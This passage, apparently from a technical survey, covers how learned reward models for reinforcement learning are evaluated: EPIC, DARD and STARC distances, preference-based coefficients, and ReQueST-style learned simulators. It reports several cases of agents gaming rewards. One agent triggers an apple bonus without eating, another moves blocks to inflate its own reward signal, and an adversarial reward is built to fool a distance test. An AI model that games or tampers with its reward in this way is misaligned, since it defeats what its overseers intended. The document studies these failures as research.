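| Learned reward, standard form | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The products of the two rows add up to 1, and the squares in each row add up to 2, so the correlation is 0.5. The distance is √(0.5/2), which is also 0.5.

A policy-training test would miss this fault until A became unreachable and the agent went to C. The distance of 0.5 gives a warning before then, but it doesn't show what the agent will do wrong or whether A will ever become unreachable.

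### The regret bound

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If R is the true reward, R̂ the learned one, and π* and π̂ their best policies, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

Here ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K has nearly the same role as in the calculation above. Neither policy may, at any time, make a transition with more than K times the probability that the coverage distribution gives it. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, a discount below 1, and policies that are exactly optimal for their rewards. A second version handles continuous spaces if the reward changes smoothly, and replaces K with a measure of how far apart the two distributions are.

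K is the only term on the right-hand side that refers to how the environment works. Unlike a policy-training test, the bound therefore also provides a guarantee for an untested environment, as long as the coverage includes the transitions that the policies will make there.

The bound is far too loose to use as a forecast. In the three-place example, suppose the agent can move from any place to any other or stay put. That makes nine transitions, so uniform coverage gives K = 9. With γ = 0.9 and the root-mean-square reward of 1.29, the bound is about 930. No policy can earn more than 20 in this environment, and the actual regret is 0 with A open and 10 with A closed. The distance would have to fall to about 0.01 before the bound ruled out any regret that is possible here. In larger problems, uniform coverage can require a K as high as the number of actions times the square of the number of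 situations, which is 40,000 for four actions and 100 situations. An engineer can still conclude from the theorem that regret goes to zero as the distance does.

### Tests in a maze with a moved wall

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts anything in practice, using a simulated maze in which a point has to travel around a wall to a goal. They trained reward models on data from the true reward in four ways: by fitting the reward directly, by learning from preference comparisons, and by using two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a reward from expert demonstrations while training a policy. They then trained new policies on each finished reward model, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

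The distances were computed only in the original maze, using rollouts from random actions, an expert, and a mixture that switched between the two.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Direct fit | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
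| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, version 1 | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, version 2 | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, small distances corresponded to good returns in both mazes, whichever rollouts supplied the coverage. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its two reward models did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. Testing only those policies would have missed the faults in both reward models, which appeared only when a new policy was trained from scratch, as in the frozen-model tests on Atari games.

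However, two very good reward models and two very bad ones make an easy test, because almost any sensible measure would tell the good from the bad.

Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward in the table, Mirage, to defeat the method. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random movement rarely gets that far and the expert never goes there, so the distance measured on their transitions was close to zero, even though training on Mirage ruins the agent. Only the mixture of rollouts, which gets around the wall and then wanders off, revealed the fault. The researchers conclude that any test that only looks at a reward model's outputs is informative only about the transitions it samples, and they recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions.

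Tien and colleagues found the same weakness in reward models that nobody had designed to deceive. In Feeding, they computed EPIC distances to the true reward for a model trained on the oracle's labels and one trained on the random teacher's noisy labels. The noisy-label model was closer to the true reward over the data used for reward learning (0.136 against 0.165) but further away over the situations that came up during policy training (0.164 against 0.130). In another comparison, a larger reward network was slightly closer than a smaller one over the reward-learning data (0.210 against 0.233) but clearly further away over the situations from policy training (0.707 against 0.598).

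This limits the method's main attraction, because finding out which situations policy training will visit requires training a policy. The ranking didn't always reverse, though. A reward model whose input left out the food particles had a distance of 0.684 on the reward-learning data, against 0.165 for one whose input included them, and it did lead to much worse feeding.

For 25 comparisons in a simple task, a quick version of EPIC took 17 seconds, while training policies took more than four hours. Computing the distance requires a few thousand sampled transitions and the ability to evaluate both rewards on any combination of situations and actions. The distance also corrects a flaw in plots of learned against true return, like the ones Ibarz and colleagues used. If trajectories start in different situations, shaping can weaken the correlation between returns even when two rewards are equivalent.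 In one test, a distance based on such correlations was 0.56 for a pair of rewards whose EPIC distance was practically zero.

### Transitions that cannot happen

The standard form of EPIC combines situations at random, so it runs the reward model on moves that the environment doesn't allow. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A hand-written reward has a definite value for that move, but a learned reward model has never had any data like it. Its output is therefore arbitrary, and EPIC uses that output to compute the distance.

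Gleave and colleagues include these moves deliberately, because a transition that is impossible in one environment may be possible in the next. Wulfe and colleagues accept a narrower claim in return for more reliable inputs. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, assumes that the environment will keep working in the same way, and draws the next situations from a model of how it works:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

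S′ is now a situation that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The last term still pairs an S′ with an S″ that may not follow from it, but the two are close together. Shaping cancels as before, and the second step is again the Pearson distance.

They tested both distances in Reacher and in a task where an agent must reach a goal among bouncing balls. For each reward, the table gives both distances from the true reward, computed with coverage from random actions, and the average return over five runs of policies trained on that reward. The first row is a hand-written reward that matches the true reward, apart from shaping, for every possible move and returns random noise for impossible ones.

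| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on impossible moves | 0.642 | 0.000 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 83.4 |
| Direct fit | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC rated the first reward as far from the true reward, although the difference could never affect an agent. In Reacher, it also rated the preference model as closer to the true reward than the direct fit, even though the preference model led to less than half the direct fit's return. DARD ranked the rewards correctly in both tasks.

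DARD distances are still hard to interpret. A distance of 0.110 went with a small loss in the bouncing-ball task, while a distance of 0.064 went with a very large loss in Reacher, so a threshold that works in one environment may not work in another. The researchers also chose the bouncing-ball inputs to make reward models unreliable on impossible moves, which favours DARD in that task.

DARD has two stated weaknesses. When all the moves available in a situation have almost the same reward, as in a robot task with very short time steps and a smooth reward, the method compares little more than noise. It also needs a model of the environment. With a learned model, the distances mostly stayed close to those from the real dynamics, but in Reacher with expert coverage they were lower (0.210 instead of 0.251 for the preference model). An error in the dynamics model can thus make a reward model look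 better than it is, which makes it harder to tell the two models' faults apart.

### Distances that bound regret from both sides

EPIC's theorem covers only the best policies for each reward, but real training often stops short of the best policy. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) also object to how the theorem measures regret. Its bound grows with the size of the reward over all transitions, including those that can't happen. They prefer to measure regret relative to the gap between the best and worst returns that any policy can get in the environment, and they prove that EPIC gives no upper bound on regret measured this way. They also note that Wulfe and colleagues derived no regret bound for DARD.

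Their alternative, Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances between reward functions. Each one removes shaping and any difference that only moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. For example, if an action leads to one of two places with equal probability, a reward of 10 for one and 0 for the other affects a policy's value in the same way as 5 for both. The method then divides each resulting reward function by its size and measures the distance between them.

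One way to do the first step is

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

where the average is over the real outcomes of action a, and V^π(s) is the return that some fixed policy π, such as random action, gets from s onwards.

The main theorem covers any two policies π₁ and π₂ for which the learned reward rates π₂ at least as high as π₁. For a given environment there is a constant U such that

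$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\cdot d(R,\hat R)$$

where J is the true return. So if training moves an agent from π₁ to π₂ because π₂ has a higher predicted return, the distance d limits how much worse π₂ can really be. A second theorem gives a lower bound of the same form, which holds for at least one pair of policies. A large distance therefore means that some apparent improvement would do real harm. The proofs assume finitely many situations and actions, and that the agent can reach every situation.

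STARC distances depend on the environment, so the result in the three-place example changes with the places the agent can reach. With the formula above, random action as the fixed policy and Euclidean length, the distance ranges from 0 to 2. It is 1 when the agent can reach all three places, because switching from B to C looks like an improvement but isn't one. If the agent can reach only B and C, the two rewards are exact opposites and the distance is 2. EPIC gives a single figure meant to hold for both environments. A STARC distance is more exact about one environment, but an engineer has to know in advance which one.

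Skalse and colleagues compared the methods on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 situations and four actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the version of STARC built in the same way. This is a real improvement, but the environments were much simpler than a robot simulation.

The results were worse in Reacher, where the distance had to be estimated from samples. Two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0, came out at 0.90. A random reward came out at 1.38 and the exact opposite at 1.71. The estimate ranked the rewards correctly, but it counts noise as distance, so an engineer who saw only the 0.90 could not tell that the reward model was equivalent to the true reward. Computing the estimate requires samples from the environment and, again, the true reward.

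### Without a true reward

All three distances compare a reward model with a reference reward, which usually isn't available outside benchmarks. One of the two workarounds Gleave and colleagues suggest is to train a stand-in reward on a very large set of human data and measure other models against it. Someone still has to establish how close the stand-in is to the true reward. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a new model is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the new model is within 0.15 of the true reward.

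The other suggestion is to compare many reward models and trust the largest group that agrees. This can find a model with an unusual training fault, but not an error that all the models share.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use human preferences as the reference instead. Their trajectory alignment coefficient takes pairs of trajectories that a person has ranked, ranks them again by their return under the reward in question, and counts agreements and disagreements:

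$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

A person can also rank gambles between trajectories. In the paper's driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A 90% chance of a safe trip with a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4 on average, which is more than staying parked. Suppose the person would rather stay parked than take that risk, but agrees with the reward on the other five pairs. The coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The disagreement also points to a crash penalty that is too small, since it must be more than 90 to match the person's choice.

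Potential shaping provably leaves the coefficient unchanged if all trajectories are infinitely long and start from the same distribution of states. The short clips in most preference datasets meet neither condition, so a harmless difference in shaping could lower a reward model's score on them.

Access to the coefficient made the 11 reinforcement learning practitioners in one study 41% more likely to pick a reward function that trained a good policy. Nine of them preferred having it. The participants chose between reward functions for a small test problem, so the study doesn't show how well the coefficient works on neural networks.

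For learned reward models, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient has the same limits as held-out accuracy because the two are nearly the same quantity. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) defines the coefficient on a finite dataset of human comparisons, where it equals twice the accuracy minus 1 if there are no ties. The Feeding reward model whose agent moved the spoon behind the person's head would still have scored about 0.95 on its test pairs.

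The number of comparisons also matters. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used the coefficient to filter candidate rewards for a racing game. This assumes that a better-aligned reward produces an agent that the same judge will like better, which the paper notes is unproven. When the researchers tested the filter on subsets drawn from 400 preferences, it predicted success reliably only when the subset was above a certain size. Their main experiments collected just 10 preferences per round for at most four rounds, so they concluded that the filter had probably contributed little.

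## Learning the simulator as well as the reward

A reward model is unreliable in situations that no judge has seen, and some of those situations are too dangerous to enter just to get a label. Rahtz and colleagues point out that an agent that learns by trial and error has to drive a car off a cliff to learn not to do it. In a programmed simulator the crash would do no harm, but many real tasks have no such simulator.

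One solution is to learn the simulator too. Engineers train a dynamics model on recordings of someone exploring the environment. If the agent then drives off a cliff in the model's predictions, a person can watch the predicted video and mark the behaviour as bad without it ever having happened. Because the dynamics model contains no rewards, engineers can reuse it for other tasks and users. However, the dynamics model can be wrong, as well as the reward model.

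### ReQueST

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization, or ReQueST. It composes clips from scratch, choosing them for what the reward model would learn from a label, whereas the 2017 method cuts its clips from whatever the policy happens to do.

It starts with recordings of random behaviour, from which it learns a generative model that assigns a probability to any trajectory τ:

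$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_0) \prod_{t} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The first factor is the probability of the starting situation, and the remaining factors make up the dynamics model. When the situations are images, an encoder compresses each one into a short list of numbers.

The judge labels every step of a clip as good, neutral or unsafe. Four classifier networks learn to predict these labels, and the reward model averages their probabilities and weights them by three fixed numbers:

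$$\hat R(s,a,s') = \sum_{c} p(c \mid s,a,s')\, R_c$$

The experimenters choose the numbers R_c by hand. In a navigation task, they used 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. If the classifiers give a step a 70% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe, its reward is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, and a planner will tend to avoid it. In a car race, they used 10, 0 and −1, so the same probabilities would give a reward of 6.9. An agent that takes too many risks may therefore have good classifiers but badly chosen values of R_c.

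### Four ways to choose a question

Ideally, ReQueST would select the clip whose labels would most improve the final agent. Nobody can calculate which clip that is for a realistic task, because the calculation requires an average over all possible trajectories, and the environment where the agent will work may be unknown. Reddy and colleagues instead use four substitute criteria, known as acquisition functions.

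One looks for steps on which the classifiers disagree. It gives each step the score

$$u = \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1 \,\|\, \bar p) + \dots + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)}{m}$$

Here m is the number of classifiers, p₁ to p_m are their predictions, p̄ is the average prediction, and D_KL measures how far a prediction is from that average. J_u(τ) is the average of u over the steps of the trajectory. Mathematically, u is the information gain that Zhou and Biyik tested, applied to labels for single steps instead of comparisons.

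Two more criteria use the predicted reward itself:

$$J_+(\tau) = \sum_{(s,a,s') \in \tau} \hat R(s,a,s'), \qquad J_-(\tau) = -J_+(\tau)$$

Maximising J₊ shows the judge the behaviour the reward model currently rates highest. If that rating is a mistake, the judge's labels correct it before any agent has acted on it. Maximising J₋ produces the behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which adds examples of danger that are rare in ordinary behaviour.

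The last criterion favours novelty. It compares a new trajectory with the set 𝒟 of trajectories already labelled:

$$J_n(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|} \sum_{\tau' \in \mathcal D} \frac{1}{|\tau||\tau'|} \sum_{s \in \tau,\, s' \in \tau'} -e^{-\lVert f(s) - f(s') \rVert}$$

The function f is the encoder. Two identical situations contribute −1 and two very different ones contribute almost 0, so trajectories far from anything in the data score highest. This helps most at the beginning, when the classifiers have been trained on so little data that their disagreement is not very informative.

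In each round, ReQueST composes one trajectory per criterion by solving

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_\tau \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

It does this by trajectory optimisation, starting with a trajectory and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the total. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty for unrealistic trajectories. At λ = 0, the optimiser can choose any sequence of situations, even one with impossible jumps. At the other extreme, it can choose only the actions, and the dynamics model determines the situations that follow.

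The judge labels the new clips, the classifiers are retrained, and the cycle repeats until the judge is satisfied. The clips help the judge decide when to stop, because they show what the reward model rates as best and worst. The agent then plans with both learned models, using model predictive control.

### A point in a square and a car on a track

Reddy and colleagues tested this with labels that a program generated from the true reward. In the navigation task, the agent is a point in a square that has to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. It starts in the lower left corner during training, but in the test it starts in the upper right, close to the trap, and has to go around the trap.

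The experiments compared ReQueST with two baselines that collected labels only for behaviour in the training environment, produced either by an agent maximising the current reward model or by random actions. Neither baseline visited the trap, so neither got a label for it. Their agents never succeeded in the test and ended up in the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model identified all the unsafe states in a separate set of recordings, and its agent never entered an unsafe state.

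The queries also revealed a case of reward hacking early. The initial demonstrations contained neutral steps in the lower left and good steps farther up and to the right, inside the goal. The reward model extrapolated from this pattern, so the first reward-maximising queries were in the far upper right corner. The program labelled them neutral, and later queries moved to the real goal.

This experiment provides limited evidence about learned simulators, because the researchers wrote the dynamics by hand and each query was a single jump from the start to any point in the square. The agent itself covers at most 0.01 of the square's width per step, so it would need more than 140 steps to cross the diagonal. The benefit came from the freedom to ask about any position and from the change of starting point. When the researchers tested the navigation agents from the original corner, and ran the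 equivalent test on a digit-recognition task, ReQueST did about as well as the baselines or worse.

The main test of a learned simulator was Car Racing, a game that shows a car from above in 64-by-64-pixel images. The researchers trained a dynamics model on the game using Ha and Schmidhuber's method. At first, the optimiser produced incomprehensible clips, even with a high λ. The researchers then started each query from a recorded frame and kept the later frames close to the dynamics model's predictions, which produced 50-step clips that made sense. Reward-minimising queries showed the car leaving the road as fast as possible, and those chosen for uncertainty showed it driving to the edge and slowing down.

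ReQueST collected more true reward here than both baselines and a version that sampled random clips from the dynamics model. Removing the reward-minimising queries hurt performance most, because the car rarely left the road without them. In the navigation task, only removing the uncertainty criterion hurt performance. These rankings are rough because each condition used three random seeds, but they give no reason to expect one criterion to suit every task.

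The agent could still enter unsafe states during the random exploration that supplied data for the dynamics model. Reddy and colleagues reply that this exploration happens only once and serves all later tasks, and that careful human demonstrations could replace the random actions.

### The apple arena

Rahtz and colleagues took up that suggestion to find out whether ReQueST would still work in a three-dimensional, first-person world when people supplied all the data.

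Their arena has two apples in the open and a third behind a gate, which opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent can drive forwards and backwards and turn, and it eats an apple by moving close to it. An episode ends when the agent eats the apple behind the gate or after 900 steps, about 15 seconds. Apple positions and the colours of the walls and floor change between episodes.

The arena has two dangerous versions. One has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge, which ends the episode. The other contains two red blocks, and the distance between them indicates the reward. A distance of roughly one metre means a reward of 0, and each extra metre adds 1. An agent that bumps into a block therefore changes its own reward signal, and any contact counts as unsafe. Each version comes in three sizes. The apples stay where they are, so a larger arena leaves more room for error.

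To collect data for the dynamics model, 20 contractors each spent 8 hours exploring, producing 15,000 trajectories and about 10 million frames. They were told to avoid the danger but otherwise to look at everything from every angle, and not to concentrate on the apples. The keyboard allowed only full-strength actions, so the software varied the strength at random to cover the full range available to the agent.

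The dynamics model has three parts and 50 million parameters. An encoder turns the frames seen so far into a list of numbers, a recurrent network updates that list for each new action, and a decoder turns the updated list into a picture. During training, the model ran on its own predictions for 150 steps, and the loss compared a sample of the resulting pictures with the real frames, pixel by pixel. Penalising errors many steps ahead helps keep long rollouts coherent. Training took about two weeks on eight graphics processors, and the researchers trained a separate model for each of the six arenas.

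### Sketches, two rounds and a bonus

Instead of using the three labels, contractors drew reward sketches over 50-frame stretches of predicted video. The guidelines set the curve's height at 0 when no apple was in view, a quarter of the maximum for a distant apple, half for a close one, and the maximum only for a very close one. The curve had to drop straight to the minimum as soon as the agent came near an edge or a block. The reward model learned to predict the curve's height from a single frame. Because few frames showed an apple up close, the training program took 40% of each batch from those frames and 30% from frames where the agent was near a hazard.

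The first round used 500 clips of random actions. For the second, a program optimised the actions in 100 clips for the highest predicted reward and in another 100 for the lowest, so the researchers kept two of the four original criteria. They report 8 hours of sketching for the first round and 2 for the second, a total of 10 hours. They also say that a sketch took about 90 seconds, which would make 17.5 hours for the 700 clips. Either total is small compared with the 160 hours of exploration.

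When sketches are based on distance, the agent collects the most reward by walking up to an apple and standing there, because eating it makes the reward disappear. The researchers wrote a rule by hand that adds 100 whenever the predicted reward reaches 0.7 and then falls to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it should when an apple vanishes. Standing beside an apple for a whole plan can earn at most about 63 after discounting, so eating one soon is worth more. The agent later found ways to trigger the bonus without eating anything. The queries in the second round could not have revealed this, because the optimiser maximised the frame-by-frame reward without the bonus.

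At deployment, the planner simulates 128 action sequences of 100 steps each. It executes the first 50 steps of the best one before planning again, so it makes at most 18 plans in an episode and doesn't react to new frames between plans. Even with the work spread over 50 machines, a 15-second episode took about 15 minutes, so a real robot would need a much faster planner.

### What the apple agent achieved

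In each arena, the researchers evaluated three reward models five times each, with 100 episodes per evaluation, and reported the median of the fifteen runs. All three models were trained on the same sketches, so the spread between runs reflects chance in training the reward model and in planning. It doesn't show how much the result would change with new sketches or a retrained dynamics model.

In the arenas with an edge, the agent ate about two of the three apples. An agent taking random actions, tuned to give it a fair chance, ate one and fell off in about half its episodes. A model-free agent, which learns by trial and error without a dynamics model, ate all three. It learned from the true reward, which was 1 point per apple and a penalty of 1 for falling. With penalties of 5 and 10, it failed to learn the task.

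ReQueST had between 3 and 20 times fewer safety violations than the model-free agent. All of its violations during training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring, which the researchers had not tried hard to prevent.

They also repeated the whole process with new sketches, leaving out the recordings in which a contractor had fallen or touched a block. The agent was about as safe as before, so it doesn't have to simulate the fall itself. The sketches already penalise approaching the edge, and careful explorers can record plenty of approaches.

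In the arenas with blocks, the model-free agent hardly learned the task. It pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which fixed its reward at a high value for the rest of the episode and masked any signal from the apples. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, although it touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas. But the comparison is unequal, because ReQueST takes its reward from the reward model, which moving a block cannot corrupt, while the model-free agent had only the reward that the blocks could corrupt.

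The researchers also tried the three labels of the original ReQueST, with "good" reserved for the moment of eating. The agent trained on these labels barely managed one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had few examples of success. A sketch, by contrast, provides information whenever an apple is in view.

The researchers varied the amount of data for each model to see how much the method needs. The agent stopped improving beyond about 250 sketches. For the dynamics model, they used up to 100,000 trajectories of random actions, and the prediction error on test data fell smoothly as a power of the dataset's size. Because that error is measured in pixels rather than in apples collected, the curve doesn't show how many hours of exploration a competent agent requires.

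### Assumptions about danger

The method assumes that people can explore the environment safely and thoroughly. In the arena, 20 contractors could share the work. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this with helicopter aerobatics, where few people have the skill and ordinary flying would not show how the helicopter behaves in a stunt, so the recordings would have to include stunts.

It also helps if the danger can be seen as the agent gets closer to it. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe as soon as it opens its grip, with no stage comparable to walking towards an edge. The researchers suggest recording drops of plastic cups, in the hope that the dynamics model will generalise to porcelain ones.

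Finally, a person has to recognise the danger in the video. This is a reasonable assumption for cliffs and red blocks, but Rahtz and colleagues doubt that it will hold for future systems that interfere with their own rewards in ways people can't detect.

### Comparisons taken from the planner

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, by Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), replaces labels for every step with comparisons of whole imagined trajectories, which planning produces with almost no extra work. In each round, the planner samples many action sequences, predicts their outcomes, keeps the ones with the highest predicted reward, and samples the next round around those. A planner normally discards the rest, but Liu and colleagues save some from every round and show the judge the pairs with the highest information gain. Early rounds supply variety,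 and the last round contains the trajectories the reward model currently rates best, so the judge can correct the model if those ratings are wrong.

The experiments compared this system with PEBBLE, which learns without a dynamics model. In each task, both received the same number of preference comparisons from a program that made no mistakes but skipped pairs that were nearly tied. The table separates the rollouts used for initial exploration from those used during later training.

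| Task | System | Exploration | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from coordinates | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| | Liu and colleagues | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
| Maze, from images | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
| | Liu and colleagues | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| Itch scratching | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | reward −46.1 |
| | Liu and colleagues | 2,500 | 8 | reward −26.9 |

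The paper concludes that a learned dynamics model greatly reduces interaction with the environment. Total interaction was indeed much lower in the image maze. In the other two tasks, the new system used far more rollouts overall, and it needs fewer only if several users or tasks share the rollouts used for exploration.

Demonstrations also helped. The system trained a policy to imitate them, ran it inside the dynamics model with varying amounts of random action, and treated the less random trajectory as better. Ten demonstrations raised success in the image maze from 25% to 69% without extra rollouts in the environment.

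The system is less safe than ReQueST. In most of the tasks it seeks out unfamiliar situations as it explores, and the agent continues to act in the real environment while the reward model is still learning. Liu and colleagues leave dangerous tasks to future work.

When no further interaction with the environment is possible, judges can compare either recorded behaviour or behaviour generated by a learned simulator. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) has judges compare pairs of recorded clips, which requires no learned simulator. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has them compare rollouts from a learned simulator and reports better returns with far fewer comparisons, in tasks that include a simulation of patients with sepsis. A method allowed to interact with the environment did better still, because it could keep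 improving its dynamics model.

### DROPJ: judges who drive and give reasons

The most direct successor to ReQueST is DROPJ, which Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*. It replaces the trajectory optimiser with a user who plays inside the learned simulator for a few minutes, occasionally crashing on purpose. A program cuts pairs of clips from these sessions for the user to compare.

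The user also says whether each clip is safe. If only one is safe, it is preferred with a label of 1. If both are safe, the user picks the better one, which gets a label of 0.75. Two unsafe clips count as a tie. The loss on a single pair labeled 0.75 is lowest when the clips' total rewards differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. With a label of 1, a larger difference always lowers the loss. The paper presents the priority for safety as a theorem, but the argument shows only that safety labels affect the reward model more strongly, not that the resulting agent will be safe.

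Kazantzidis and colleagues tested DROPJ in Car Racing with human labels, because the game's own score doesn't match imagined clips. They first compared played clips with ReQueST's optimised ones, using the original three labels for both. The played clips were more varied and led to higher returns at every number of labels. They were also quicker to make. The user needed about 5 minutes to play ten episodes, while the optimiser took over 3 minutes for each 50-step clip, or about 145 minutes for 45 clips.

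Switching from labels to comparisons improved the return again for the same amount of human time. Asking about safety added less than a second per question and changed how the car drove. With the weights above, the mean return was 2,097 and the car never touched the grass. When every preference had a label of 1, regardless of the reason for it, the return was 2,423 and the car spent 6% of its steps on the grass. A model-free agent with the true reward reached a return of about 2,800, but took thousands of unsafe steps to get there.

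Each result is an average over ten test runs, and the main results appear to rest on one person's labels. A second labeller's answers gave nearly the same return, 2,086, again with no time on the grass. The two labellers disagreed on 2% of the questions that involved an unsafe clip and 23% of the others. The dynamics model was trained on 600 recorded drives. With only 25 drives, the agent performed worse but could still drive, and with 10 it failed completely.

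In a harder version with potholes and other cars, users named the most serious hazard in each pair, and each hazard had its own weight. Lowering the weight for collisions with cars made the agent collide with them more often, as intended, but it also hit slightly more potholes. The reward for potholes had not changed, but the other cars were knocking the agent into them. Someone who looked only at the pothole count could easily have blamed the wrong part of the reward model.

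*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, published in July 2026, keeps the same four steps: learn the simulator, play in it, learn the reward and plan with both. DROPJ's users could skip a clip when the simulator produced something impossible, which protects the reward model but does not fix the simulator. *RENEW* uses human preferences to repair the simulator.

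Larger learned simulators have also appeared, though without human judges. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), a transformer learns to predict video from actions, and then learns a policy and a reward model for given tasks. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy using only imagined rollouts. The reward model and the policy are small output networks attached to the same transformer that predicts the video, which makes it harder to replace one of them without changing the rest.

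## Checking the learned simulator and the reward model before deployment

Running an agent in a learned simulator for whole episodes can show whether it behaves safely before it acts in the real environment, but only if the dynamics model stays coherent for a whole episode and closely matches the real environment. Rahtz and colleagues couldn't use this test because their dynamics model met neither condition.

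The model was still good enough for planning, because the planner received real frames every 50 steps. But a test episode inside the simulator could last 900 steps with no real frame after the start, so each error would feed into the next prediction.

A better dynamics model would not entirely solve the problem, because a plan that exploits one of its remaining errors will also look good when tested inside it.

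Rahtz and colleagues therefore checked each part of the system separately.

### The recordings and the dynamics model

The researchers first arranged the contractors' exploration recordings in a grid and played them at high speed. Exploring was dull work, and some contractors had spent some recordings mostly idle or driving in a straight line. To see how common this was, the researchers plotted, for each recording, how many steps had no action, how often the action changed, and how many different actions there were.

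Recordings with varied actions can still miss important situations, such as eating an apple. The researchers checked for these situations using the true rewards from the Unity program. Real environments don't provide such rewards, so the researchers suggest training classifiers on some of the recordings to recognise each important situation, then using them to count how often it occurs in the rest.

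To test the dynamics model, the researchers held back some recordings, gave the model a starting situation and the recorded actions, and compared its predicted video with the real one. The final loss was about 15 on the training recordings and 30 on the held-out ones, which suggests some memorisation. The loss is calculated over pixels, and a distant apple covers very few of them, so the model could leave the apple out of its prediction and still score well. For this reason, the researchers also watched the predicted videos.

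The researchers also explored the learned simulator themselves with a keyboard, which let them try things the held-out recordings might not contain, such as going off the edge backwards. They found that the two methods together let them judge the model's quality reliably.

### The sketches and the reward model

Rahtz and colleagues looked for bad reward sketches by training a small reward model on all the sketches and sorting them by training loss. The sketches with the highest loss tended to have serious mistakes. The researchers corrected those mistakes, retrained the model and sorted again, until they found no more problems.

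This method finds sketches that are inconsistent with the others. A single contractor drew the sketches in each round, so a mistake they made habitually might not have stood out.

The researchers also counted how many sketches stayed close to zero and how many rose above 0.7 or fell below −0.7. These counts can show that a dataset contains hardly any apples or hazards.

To test the reward model, the researchers sorted individual frames from the sketch data into three groups by sketched reward (close to an apple, close to a hazard, and neither) and held back part of each group. Few clips showed an apple being eaten, so a random split might have put all of those in the training set. If they split the groups frame by frame, as their description suggests, nearly identical frames from one clip could have ended up in both the training set and the test set, which would make the test loss misleadingly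 low.

In the most informative check, a researcher steered through the learned simulator with a graph of the predicted reward overlaid on the video. This quickly showed whether the reward rose for every apple and how it changed for the apple behind the closed gate. But because a person has to steer, the check is too slow for comparing dozens of reward models with different training settings.

### A test loss that matched performance poorly

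A program can compute the test loss for any number of models, but Rahtz and colleagues report, without giving a figure, that it correlated "relatively poorly" with the agent's performance.

They offer two explanations. One is that the sketched clips came from random actions or from a search for extreme predicted rewards, so they didn't necessarily resemble what the agent would see when deployed.

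The other is the quality of the sketches. The agent was sensitive to exact reward values because it got the hand-written bonus for eating an apple only if the predicted reward had reached 0.7. People find it hard to judge the distance to an apple consistently, especially in blurry video.

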